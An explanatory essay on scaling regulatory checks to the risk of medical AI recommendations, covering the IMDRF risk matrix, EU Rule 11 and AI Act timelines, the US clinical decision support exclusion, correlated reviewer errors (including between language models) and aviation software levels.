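# Risk-based regulation of AI recommendations: scaling checks to risk, and what the checks can show

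## What it means to scale checks to the risk of a recommendation

Risk-based regulation of AI matches the scrutiny a system receives to the harm it could do. A regulator or hospital that works this way approves a low-risk tool on the basis of a short form, but requires the maker of a high-risk tool to produce evidence of safety first. Most of the law and evidence comes from medicine, where regulators had been sorting devices by risk for decades before hospitals began using machine learning.

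A recommendation is an AI output that proposes a diagnosis, treatment or other action for a particular case. For example, a hospital assistant that reads patients' records might remind a nurse that a 70-year-old patient has not had this winter's flu vaccination. It might also suggest that a doctor renew a blood-pressure tablet that another patient has taken for six years without trouble, or raise a diabetic woman's evening insulin dose from 18 units to 24.

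In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, the law professor Nicholson Price (2017) gives a simple example of how such an output is produced. Someone takes a set of patients whose blood pressure was recorded at the start of a year, sorts them into ten groups from lowest to highest, and calculates what fraction of each group had heart failure during the year. The result is a table in which one can look up the matching row for a new patient. Price calls the process of making the table the research algorithm and the process of looking up a patient the prediction algorithm. Machine learning often replaces the table with rules too complex for anyone to follow, and sometimes even the people who programmed the learning do not know exactly which factors decide the result. Price calls the use of such models in health care black-box medicine.

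The assistant's three recommendations differ mainly in risk, which combines how severe the harm from a wrong recommendation would be with how likely that harm is. If the flu reminder is wrong because the patient already had the injection at a pharmacy, a nurse loses two minutes. A wrong renewal could do more harm, since the tablet may have begun to strain the patient's kidneys, but the damage usually builds slowly and a routine blood test has a fair chance of catching it. If 24 units of insulin is too much, the woman's blood sugar may fall overnight while she is asleep and nobody is watching, and a severe fall can cause seizures, coma or death. Because likelihood also counts, an insulin function that erred once in ten million recommendations might carry less risk than a renewal function that chose the wrong tablet every week.

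A hospital would probably call these low, medium and high risk. Each label is a risk grade, the class a scheme gives to a product, a use or a single recommendation to decide which checks it needs. The grade is somebody's judgement about the risk, so it can be wrong. It can also be too coarse. If the hospital gives the whole assistant one grade, the flu reminder and the insulin dose get the same checks, which will be too strict for the reminder or too weak for the dose.

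The checks are supposed to produce assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that harm from a system stays below a stated level. A maker that reports having tested the insulin function thoroughly has not stated a level of harm. It could do so by claiming that fewer than one in a thousand of its recommendations would cause a severe fall in blood sugar, but it would still need to provide evidence for that claim.

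### Procedural, outcome and reasons checks

When an opaque algorithm recommends an insulin dose, Price asks, "how do we know that dose is correct?" He notes that apps that calculate insulin doses, which patients can use without a clinician, have frequently made calculation errors. There are several ways to try to answer his question, and they produce different kinds of evidence.

A procedural check looks at how people built a system or how they prepared its users. For the insulin function, an auditor might read the documentation of the training data to find out which hospitals supplied it, how many of the patients had kidney disease, and whether every site recorded glucose in the same units. The auditor might also ask whether the nurses who will see the recommendations have had any training in the function's limits. These checks show whether competent people took reasonable care, but an auditor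 can complete them without seeing any of the doses the function recommends.

An outcome check tests whether recommendations turn out right. Here an evaluator would run the function on new patients and compare its doses with what happened to their blood sugar, or with the doses that diabetes specialists would have chosen. A developer who uses the same data to pick the best model and measure its accuracy will tend to overestimate that accuracy, a problem that *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes as optimistic bias. External validation avoids this by testing the model on patients from places or times that did not supply its training data. Results from another hospital show whether the accuracy carries over to a new setting, and results from patients who arrived after training show whether it has lasted. The check reports how often the doses are right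 and for which patients.

In a reasons check, the evaluator tests which features of the input drive a recommendation and judges whether they bear on the question. The evaluator could raise the recent glucose readings in the diabetic woman's record and see whether the proposed dose goes up. The next test could be to restore the readings, change only the name of her ward, and see whether the dose stays the same. If it changes with the ward, the model has probably picked up a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data without bearing on the medical question. Perhaps patients on that ward happened to need more insulin in the years the data came from. *Big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence* describes a real case, a skin-lesion classifier that treated a ruler beside the lesion as a sign of cancer.

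People disagree about whether machines should have to give reasons. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* raises the complaint that accurate image classifiers don't explain their judgments, but it also notes that doctors can't always fully explain their own inferences. Medicine tolerates this in doctors partly because it checks them in other ways. Tech Xplore's *Law professor suggests a way to validate and integrate deep learning medical* (2018) draws the comparison with the long and difficult training doctors complete before they are allowed to diagnose. In the terms used above, a medical degree is a procedural check. It gives some confidence in a doctor's reasoning because teachers and examiners have spent years asking the student to explain it, whereas documentation of a model's training data includes nothing equivalent.

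### The case for scaling

Few people can carry out any of these checks. Patients lack the training, and it would be very inefficient for each patient to judge each algorithm, so Price classes medical algorithms as credence goods, products whose quality the buyer has to take on someone else's word. Developers know their products best, but their incentives limit how far anyone should trust their own evaluations. The checks therefore fall to a limited number of regulators, hospital evaluation teams and outside researchers, and the main argument for scaling checks to risk is that these people should spend their time where errors would do the most harm.

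Dividing evaluation time equally among functions can leave a dangerous fault undetected. Suppose a hospital's evaluation team has 300 hours a year and the assistant has 30 functions, of which 25 are about as harmless as the flu reminder, four resemble the tablet renewal, and one is the insulin function. Comparing one past recommendation with the patient's record takes 15 minutes. With equal shares, the insulin function gets ten hours, enough to check 40 cases. If it has a dangerous fault that appears in one recommendation in a hundred, the chance that 40 randomly chosen cases include no example of the fault is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so the team would more likely than not approve the function.

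If the team instead spends 200 hours on insulin, it can read 800 cases, and the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.99 to the power of 800, or roughly one in 3,000. The other 100 hours allow 50 cases for each of the four medium-risk functions and eight for each harmless one. A fault of the same frequency in a flu reminder would then be missed about 92% of the time, up from 67%, but few hospitals would hesitate to accept that trade-off. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a reviewer recognises every fault on sight and that someone has correctly worked out which functions are harmless.

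The idea that checks should scale with risk is also common in writing on clinical AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Health Care Applications* contrasts medicine with a free translation service, where an error at worst leaves a customer dissatisfied and the provider can improve the product after release as mistakes come in. Clinical tools need thorough validation before use, and the requirements are stricter when the consequences of error are more serious.

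Delaying a good algorithm can also do harm, because it leaves the errors of current practice in place. Price points out that regulators tend to treat current practice as a neutral baseline when they judge new technology, even though it is full of errors. He cites research that puts the error rate in reading radiology images at around 30%. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and regulators designed them for products that stay the same, whereas some algorithms change as they take in new data. Price therefore advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs and medical devices, to consider moderate preapproval requirements in high-risk situations and to settle for simple registration in lower-risk ones, with robust monitoring after release in both.

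This second argument supports scaling less clearly than the first. Price's opening example is an algorithm that watches the vital signs of trauma patients and calls for help before they bleed to death. If the algorithm works, patients could die during each month of delay. But patients could also die if staff come to rely on it and it misses signs that a person would have noticed. The tools that can do the most harm are often the ones that can do the most good, and a scheme that scales checks to risk will delay those tools longest. The harm from delay is a strong reason to check flu reminders lightly. For insulin and haemorrhage tools, it is a reason to use checks that yield a lot of evidence per month of waiting, so the quality of the checks matters more than their number.

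### Price's three steps, and who can carry them out

Price (2018), in *Big Data and Black-Box Medical Algorithms*, considers what that evidence might look like. He starts from the problem that the new algorithms are often both opaque and changeable. Opacity rules out the usual approach of judging a treatment by understanding how it works. Changeability, which he calls plasticity, means that the algorithm in use in June may differ from the one a regulator approved in January.

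Price proposes validating algorithms in three steps, which he labels procedure, reliability and performance. In the procedural step, according to Tech Xplore, developers follow methods that fit established vetting techniques and train their algorithms on high-quality data. Reliability comes from testing the algorithm on independent data sets, beyond the data of its current and past users. For performance, Price wants reports on how well the algorithm works on real cases once it is in use (TechNewsLit, 2018). With the insulin function, these steps would mean auditing the training records, then testing the algorithm on records from a hospital that had no part in the training, and then tracking patients' blood sugar after staff act on the recommendations.

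The running tally deals with plasticity best because it keeps producing evidence after each update. Price adds that developers can use the performance reports to train new algorithms and update existing ones. But a case used to train the updated model can no longer serve as an independent test of it, so a hospital that uses every case for training will need cases from new patients for testing.

Price's procedural step is a procedural check, the other two are outcome checks, and none is a reasons check. This follows from his view of black-box medicine. If nobody can say which factors drive the result, it is sensible to evaluate the algorithm from outside, using information about its development, its validation and, perhaps most usefully, its training data. TechNewsLit describes the tension Price sees between restricting medicine to models simple enough to understand and trusting the results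 of opaque ones without question. His middle course is heavy validation. Doctors would accept a recommendation because of the algorithm's track record and how it was built, without knowing what in the patient's file produced the recommendation.

A hospital cannot do all of this itself. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) considers what negligence law should expect of doctors and hospitals that act on recommendations they cannot explain. He concludes that they are poorly placed to evaluate substantive accuracy, meaning whether the algorithm's outputs are correct. They can evaluate its procedural quality by looking at the developer's expertise and whether independent external validation is available, and he argues that the law should require them to take due care in doing so. A hospital pharmacist who cannot re-test the insulin function can still find out whether anyone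 outside the company has tested it, and on which patients.

The chapter's abstract applies this duty to black-box algorithms in general and doesn't mention the risk of the recommended treatment. Price proposes scaling checks to risk in his advice to the FDA. A hospital that demands more procedural evidence for insulin recommendations than for flu reminders is combining these two ideas. That is reasonable, but Price argues for scaling with a regulator in mind, one that can compel answers.

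Hospitals often cannot compel developers to disclose information about their algorithms. Developers keep this information secret to protect a competitive advantage, sometimes including flaws they know about. Some also bind customers with nondisclosure agreements, so a hospital that has learned where an algorithm goes wrong may not be free to warn others. Price proposes that the FDA require developers to disclose accurate information to the agency, which would then share it with hospitals, insurers and doctors. Without some such requirement, a duty to evaluate procedural quality could amount to little more than reading the developer's marketing material.

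Even with full disclosure, it is uncertain how much assurance the extra checks at higher grades provide. Checking 800 cases in the invented hospital would almost certainly expose a fault that affects one recommendation in a hundred. It would miss a fault that affects one in a thousand about 45% of the time, and a hospital that adjusts 50 insulin doses a day would meet that fault roughly every three weeks. Twenty times as much checking is a real improvement, but it may still not be enough to show that harm stays below the level the hospital has promised. So the first thing to establish about any such scheme is whether the extra checks at higher grades give real assurance or only add paperwork.

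The other difficulty is whether the model has sound reasons, meaning that it relies on features that bear on the medical question and would still do so in other settings. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Health Care Applications* leaves open whether good performance is enough when nobody can explain a model's results. Price's division of labour makes this question pressing, because it gives hospitals the procedural checks but gives no one in particular the job of checking the model's reasons. It is unclear whether a careful audit of how people built the insulin function and trained its users can show that the 24 units came from the woman's glucose readings and not from the name of her ward.

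## Grading the risk of a recommendation

Regulators usually grade the risk of a recommendation by the software's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that the maker declares in its specifications and instructions. They seldom try to calculate how likely a particular recommendation is to hurt someone. Grading by intended use is quick and can be done before anyone has used the software on a patient, but the grade depends heavily on what the maker chooses to write.

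### The IMDRF matrix

European regulators have borrowed heavily from a matrix by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a phone app or a program on a hospital server.

To use the matrix, a maker first decides how serious the patient's situation is. A situation is critical if accurate or fast action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The user may have no time to think about the output, or the patients may be fragile, as children are. In a serious situation, the disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, and the user normally has time to notice a bad recommendation. A non-serious situation develops slowly and predictably and needs only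 minor treatment.

The maker then decides what role the information plays. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking up early signs of a disease or by helping a doctor use a drug safely. It informs clinical management if it only lists options or gathers information, without triggering action in the near term. The two answers together give a category from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact).

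| What the software's information does | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Only informs management | II | I | I |

The role of the information can change the category even when the disease stays the same. Under IMDRF's categories, software that analyses the structure of a skin lesion and identifies it as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what the doctor already knows, is in category III.

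Some of the results are odd. In its own examples, IMDRF puts a program that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus in category III because it treats a condition. It puts a program that calculates mealtime insulin doses for diabetic patients only in category II, because the program aids treatment and IMDRF does not regard the condition as normally time-critical. Yet too much insulin can kill a patient overnight, and it is hard to see how a tinnitus program could. Under a note in the same document, the maker should treat a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists. That would move the insulin program up to category III, unless one assumes that the patients using it have a professional to turn to.

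Risk depends on both how likely information is to be wrong and how much harm it could then cause, but the matrix measures only the harm. An insulin calculator that errs every week therefore gets the same category as one that errs once in ten years. IMDRF lists sixteen things that affect patient safety, including how heavily users depend on the output and whether they can see the software's inputs and methods. It grades on only the two factors in the matrix because a description of the intended use cannot settle most of the others, which makers are supposed to deal with during design and maintenance. That is reasonable for a scheme that has to work before release, but it allows two insulin functions to share a category even when nurses can follow the reasoning of only one.

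Regulators have to decide for themselves how to use the matrix, which IMDRF did not write as law. IMDRF (2025) has since published a longer document on how to characterise medical software and link its features to particular risks.

### Rule 11 and the EU AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts devices in class I, IIa, IIb or III, from the lowest risk to the highest. Under the version of Rule 11 now in force, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in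 class I.

Almost any treatment decision could kill someone in unlucky circumstances, so a literal reading of the rule would put much software in class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities that issues guidance on the MDR, avoids this with a table that translates the IMDRF matrix into EU classes. Software used to treat or diagnose in a critical situation is class III. Software used to drive clinical management in a critical situation, or to treat or diagnose in a serious one, is class IIb. Everything else in the table is class IIa. The table has no class I, which is consistent with the complaint in Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that the present rule leaves virtually no medical software in that class.

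In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, the Commission wanted to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and to stop software from ending up in classes that are too high. The proposed text makes class I the default and then lists exceptions:

- Class III covers critical situations with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
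- Class IIb covers serious situations with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, and software that drives management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa covers non-serious situations, software that drives management in a serious situation, and software that informs management in a critical or serious one.

The exceptions seem to leave no software in class I, the default. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, points out that even software for non-serious situations would fall in class IIa, which makes it hard to think of any that would stay in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also concludes that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above. Some products in the higher classes could still move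 down a class.

The existing rule therefore still applies. In July 2026 the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file published a draft report that rewords the Commission's version. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* calls the new wording arguably simpler to apply but little help to manufacturers hoping for class I. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote at its 14–17 December session and must then negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states, so a new Rule 11 is unlikely before 2027.

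The EU AI Act builds on these classes. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the product-safety laws the Act lists, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical software needs such an assessment if it is in class IIa or above, but not if it is in class I, so AI software in the upper classes is high-risk. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that triage emergency patients, but most high-risk medical AI qualifies through its device class. The Act's high-risk category does not distinguish between the upper classes, so AI software in class IIa has the same status as AI software in class III.

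Makers do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that delayed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will apply to the separate list of uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original law required for products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

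By then, medical devices may no longer follow this route. Medical Device Network reports that the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would take them out of the AI Act's high-risk scope. The Omnibus negotiations gave machinery a full exemption from direct application of the Act. Medical devices got only a limited mechanism for trimming duties that the MDR already covers, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). The Parliament's health committee now wants to remove the duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules suited to medical devices. TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies that earn money from independent checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

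### The US exclusion for decision support

US law starts by asking whether the software is a device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device, which puts it beyond most of the FDA's powers. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
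2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

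The fourth criterion matters most for AI. A nurse who sees a flu shot reminder can check the patient's record and confirm that it lists no flu shot this winter. A doctor who sees only "24 units" cannot review the basis for that dose. The doctor could work out a dose independently, but that would not explain the recommended one.

Transparency plays no part in IMDRF's choice of category, but in the US an opaque function can be a device when a transparent function with the same purpose is not. The severity of the possible harm has little effect on this classification. A program that matches cancer patients to published treatment guidelines and shows the doctor each step could qualify for the exclusion from device law, although a wrong match could be fatal. Congress was in effect relying on clinicians to catch bad recommendations when they can see the basis for them.

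In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies the criteria. Under the narrow reading in its 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion, and software that named one specific treatment was a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This removes an incentive for makers to add alternatives that no doctor would choose. But the maker initially decides when only one option is appropriate.

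The exclusion still does not cover software for time-critical decisions. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. The new guidance ties it to the fourth, which fits better because a doctor who has seconds to respond to a warning cannot review its basis, however clearly the screen presents it. The exclusion also covers only software for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies continue to apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

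### The three recommendations compared

The table below gives risk grades for the hospital assistant's flu reminder, tablet renewal and insulin dose under each scheme. The grades are a reasonable reading of the schemes, but an expert could dispute several of them.

| Recommendation | IMDRF category | Rule 11 in force | AI Act | US exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu reminder | I | IIa, or not a device | High-risk only if it is a device in class IIa or above | Probably applies |
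| Tablet renewal | I or II | IIa or IIb | High-risk | Depends on the design |
| Insulin dose | II, III or IV | IIa to III | High-risk | Does not apply |

The flu reminder informs a nurse of a preventive option for people who may not be ill, so it falls in IMDRF's lowest category. In the EU, the maker could argue that software that only checks whether a record contains an entry isn't a medical device. If that argument fails, the guidance table puts the reminder in class IIa. Because the assistant uses AI, the AI Act would then classify the reminder as high-risk, along with the insulin dose.

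The renewal suggestion supports the use of a medicine, so it counts as driving clinical management. High blood pressure usually develops slowly, which suggests a non-serious situation and category I, but a maker worried about the patient's kidneys might call the situation serious, which would put the suggestion in category II. Under Rule 11, the same worry could raise the class from IIa to IIb. In the US, the function probably falls outside device law if the screen shows the latest blood pressure, the kidney tests and the relevant guideline, and offers to renew, change or stop the tablet. If the screen shows only the word "renew", the function probably falls under device law, because a doctor will often have other reasonable options and can see no basis for preferring this one.

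The insulin dose gets the widest range of grades. By analogy with IMDRF's example it is in category II, which corresponds to class IIa in the EU guidance table. However, Rule 11 refers to decisions that could cause death. A nighttime overdose could do so, which points to class III. A grader who considers a hospital patient at risk of severe low blood sugar to be in a critical situation would choose category III, or category IV if nurses give whatever dose the function proposes. In the US the function fails the fourth criterion if nobody can see how it reached the dose. It would probably fail the third as well, because 24 units is unlikely to be the only appropriate dose when 22 might also work. If it reads the output of a continuous glucose sensor, it may also fail the first.

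The schemes differ most in how they grade the recommendation that could do the most harm, largely because they differ on how much protection the clinician provides.

### Product, intended use or single output

All these grades assume the insulin function is a separate product. If the maker declares the whole assistant as one product for use across several conditions, the highest category applies under IMDRF's rule. The flu reminder would then have the same grade as the insulin function, and each small change to the reminder could require the maker to follow procedures designed for high-risk software.

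The maker can avoid this by declaring each function separately. IMDRF gives a piece of software its own category even when it works as a module in a larger system. That is sensible for the flu reminder but risky where modules depend on each other. For example, a separate module might collect glucose readings from the wards and pass them to the insulin function. Because it only gathers information, it could easily end up in category I. But if it mixes up two units of measurement, the insulin function will receive false readings and may recommend a dangerous dose even though its own code has no errors. A good grader would therefore check where a module's output goes.

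A hospital could go further and grade each recommendation as it appears. Suppose the insulin function proposes 50 doses a day and a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 12.5 hours. If only five of the proposals change the dose by more than a fifth, the hospital could grade those as high-risk and have the pharmacist check them in 75 minutes. They would include the proposed rise from 18 to 24 units, which is an increase of a third.

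Grading single outputs uses information that a regulator cannot have before release, such as this patient's kidney function or what she ate today. But the hospital then relies on a sorting rule that can be wrong, so the rule needs testing too. For example, if the woman has stopped eating before an operation, staying at 18 units may be dangerous, but a rule based only on the size of the change would let that recommendation through.

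### When the declared use is not the real use

A grade based on the declared use can be wrong from the first day a ward uses the software. If the maker declares the insulin function for adults who eat normal meals, and a hospital uses it for patients on tube feeding, the risk changes but the grade doesn't. IMDRF tells makers to reconsider the category when a change to the software alters its definition, but a hospital can extend the use without any change to the software.

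European law partly addresses this. The MDR requires makers to plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Under the AI Act, a hospital that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. This gives hospitals a strong reason to stay within the declared use, but only if someone notices when they go beyond it.

General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. A doctor might paste the diabetic woman's readings into one and ask for an evening dose. The chatbot could answer 24 units, the same as the graded function would, and a wrong answer would do the same harm. But the chatbot's maker has declared no medical purpose for it, so it is normally not a medical device and has no grade. If the hospital builds the chatbot into its record system and sets it up to propose insulin doses, the hospital has given it a medical purpose, and regulators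 have someone to hold responsible. They have no comparable way to oversee thousands of doctors who each use a chatbot on their own.

A declared use can become inaccurate even if the software and the patients stay the same. Software that a maker describes as informing clinicians may in effect decide for them once they stop questioning it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, gives reason to expect this. For example, a nurse who has accepted the last 200 recommended doses may enter the next one without opening the glucose chart. Software used this way could belong in category IV of the IMDRF matrix rather than category II.

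COCIR proposes that the EU drop the distinction between informing and driving and instead ask whether a health professional oversees the output. Without oversight, software for critical situations would fall in class III and software for serious ones in class IIb. With oversight, both would fall in class IIa. Software for non-serious situations would be in class I either way. COCIR argues that authorities can examine oversight by asking whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that person can override it, and whether the review is more than a formality.

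These are better questions than whether a dose "informs" or "drives". But under COCIR's draft text, the grade still depends on whether the maker intends professionals to oversee the output, and a maker can write "for use under professional oversight" as easily as "for information". The insulin function would drop from class III to class IIa because of a nurse's review that may not happen. Oversight justifies a lower grade only if someone checks that it happens in the hospitals that use the software.

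### The rewards of a lower grade

Makers have good reasons to want a lower class. In the EU, only class I devices are self-certified. Other medical software must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal* (2025) identifies the end of that assessment as the main benefit for devices that move down. The maker writes the intended use, which determines the class, so it can often choose wording that leads to a lower class. COCIR, which represents makers, warns that under the Commission's proposal companies could describe a product as "informing" clinicians, so that similar products would end up in different classes.

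The maker of the renewal function can sincerely believe that a doctor makes the final decision. But when two descriptions are both defensible and one saves the company a lot of money, the company has a reason to favor that one.

Regulators face pressure in the other direction. The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview, describes divisions within a regulator each arguing that their own area is high-risk in order to get more resources. Officials also fear that something will go wrong while they are responsible. If both pressures operate, a grade may reflect who argued harder as well as how dangerous the software is.

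Authorities can correct a wrong class later, but at present they first have to suspect that something is wrong, and they have little reason to look closely at products that their makers have placed in the lowest class. The Parliament's draft report would help authorities make corrections by giving the Commission power to settle a device's classification for the whole EU. It would also let notified bodies, makers and the Commission ask an expert panel for an opinion when an authority questions the class of a device already on sale.

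### Low risk in large numbers

Even an accurate grade can mislead, because it describes the risk of one use and doesn't account for the number of uses. Suppose a function graded low-risk causes harm in 1 of 100,000 uses, and hospitals use it 50 million times a year. It harms 500 people a year. If a function graded high-risk causes harm in 1 of 1,000 uses and specialists use it 20,000 times a year, it harms 20 people, although each use is 100 times as likely to cause harm.

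The low-grade function may still be the lower priority. If the 500 people each suffer a week of avoidable flu and the 20 suffer brain damage, most hospitals would start with the 20. But a regulator who sees only the two grades cannot make that comparison, because it depends on the number of uses and the severity of each case.

The larger number of cases may also be harder to notice. If 1,000 hospitals share the 50 million uses equally, each will see one case every two years on average, and its staff will probably put it down to bad luck. If 20 hospitals share the 20,000 uses, each will see about one case a year, in a function its staff already watch closely. This problem is worse for software than for most hardware, because every copy can carry the same fault. IMDRF notes that makers often lose control of how widely copies of their software spread, but its matrix takes no account of the number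 of copies. The matrix considers the disease's effect on public health, as when software screens for a pandemic, but not how many people use the software.

Regulators faced this problem before AI. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, a pair of articles on how regulators handle low risks, Black and Baldwin (2012) observe that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". In the first article, they note that regulators tend to concentrate on high risks at first, even though low-risk firms and activities usually make up most of what they regulate. A regulator may be right to give some risks little attention, but it has to justify that decision, and the justification affects which methods it can then use.

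In the second article, Black and Baldwin offer a framework for choosing those methods, the Good Regulatory Intervention Design (GRID). It sorts activities by the nature of the risk and of the organisation that creates it, and the regulator uses the result to decide which tools to use and how intensively. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation* (2019) applies GRID to risks that occur often and do little damage each time. The paper stresses that people and organisations differ in how willing and able they are to comply, and that many of those who create such risks meet a regulator only once.

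For the flu reminder, this would mean treating two makers differently even if their software is identical. A large company that supplies 1,000 hospitals has the staff and data to count errors across all of them, so a regulator could require it to report the total each year. A small clinic whose only programmer wrote its reminder would struggle to do that and would contribute few cases anyway, so a short checklist would probably achieve more there. Neither would need the full assessment that suits an insulin function.

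Some existing rules take total harm into account. The MDR requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents, even when no single incident is serious, if the rise could upset the balance of benefits and risks. When the Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's separate high-risk list, it must consider how widely people use such systems and how many people they could harm. But the MDR's reporting duty applies only to increases, so it wouldn't cover a function that harms 500 people every year from the start. If nurses don't report wrong reminders, the maker may never learn the total. In the US, a flu reminder that meets the four criteria falls outside device reporting, so possibly nobody would count the people it harms.

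## Deciding how many checks each grade gets, and how deep

Once a hospital has graded its insulin function as high-risk, it has to decide what extra scrutiny the grade requires. The simplest option is to add reviewers. If one pharmacist compares each proposed dose with the patient's record, a second can do the same. The hospital can also look for a more independent reviewer, such as a pharmacist from another hospital who has no stake in the project.

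Evaluators can also use a stronger study design. A test on stored records is cheap, but the records only show what happened after the doses that doctors gave. In a silent trial, the function runs on current patients while staff cannot see its output, so evaluators learn how well it works on today's data without putting anyone at risk. A randomised trial, which assigns some wards to use the function and others to carry on as before, costs far more but shows directly whether patients do better.

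The timing of checks also matters, because a pharmacist can prevent an overdose only by reviewing the dose before the nurse injects it. A review the next morning can only help prevent later overdoses. But review before injection delays every patient, including the large majority whose dose was right. If the function proposes 50 doses a day and the pharmacist reviews them once a week, nurses will have given up to 350 doses before anyone looks. Weekly review would be reckless for insulin but reasonable for flu reminders.

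### What a second check adds

Suppose a pharmacist misses 10% of the function's wrong doses, so 100 out of 1,000 get past her. If a second pharmacist also misses 10%, and his misses are independent of hers, he catches 90 of those 100, leaving 10 of the original 1,000, or 1%, that get past both.

His misses probably do have something to do with hers. Both read the same record, both trained in similar places, and some errors are hard for anyone to see. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two pharmacists miss exactly the same doses. If each check misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is:

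p² + r × p(1 − p)

The p² term is the joint miss rate for independent checks. The rest is the covariance, or how much more often the two misses coincide than they would by chance. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second pharmacist now catches only 45 of the 100 doses that got past the first. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

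A weaker check can therefore be more useful if it fails in different ways from the first. Adding a second reviewer who misses 20% of errors, but independently of the first, brings the joint miss rate down to 2%, which is lower than with a second reviewer who misses only 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. For example, if the diabetic woman has stopped eating and nobody has written it down, every pharmacist who reads her record will approve the 24 units, but a nurse who goes to her bedside might not.

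In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The students had not copied from each other, but they tended to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs.

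The same problem arises when one AI model checks another, an attractive option because a model can review every case for very little money. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable. In addition, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models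 that resembled them.

A hospital can't take r for its own checks from either result, because agreeing on a wrong answer to an exam question is different from missing the same wrong dose. It could estimate r by planting 200 wrong doses among real ones and having both checkers review them all. If each misses 20, including 11 that both miss, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and r is about 0.5. Few schemes seem to require such a test, although it costs little and shows whether the second check is worth having.

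### Aviation's software levels

Aircraft makers have tied checks to risk for decades. Their main software standard dates from the early 1980s, and RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, published the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. Engineers work out the worst thing that could happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed, which gives the software a level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as tracing the code back to written requirements. It also determines how many of them require independence, which broadly means someone other than the person who produced the work must verify it.

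| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

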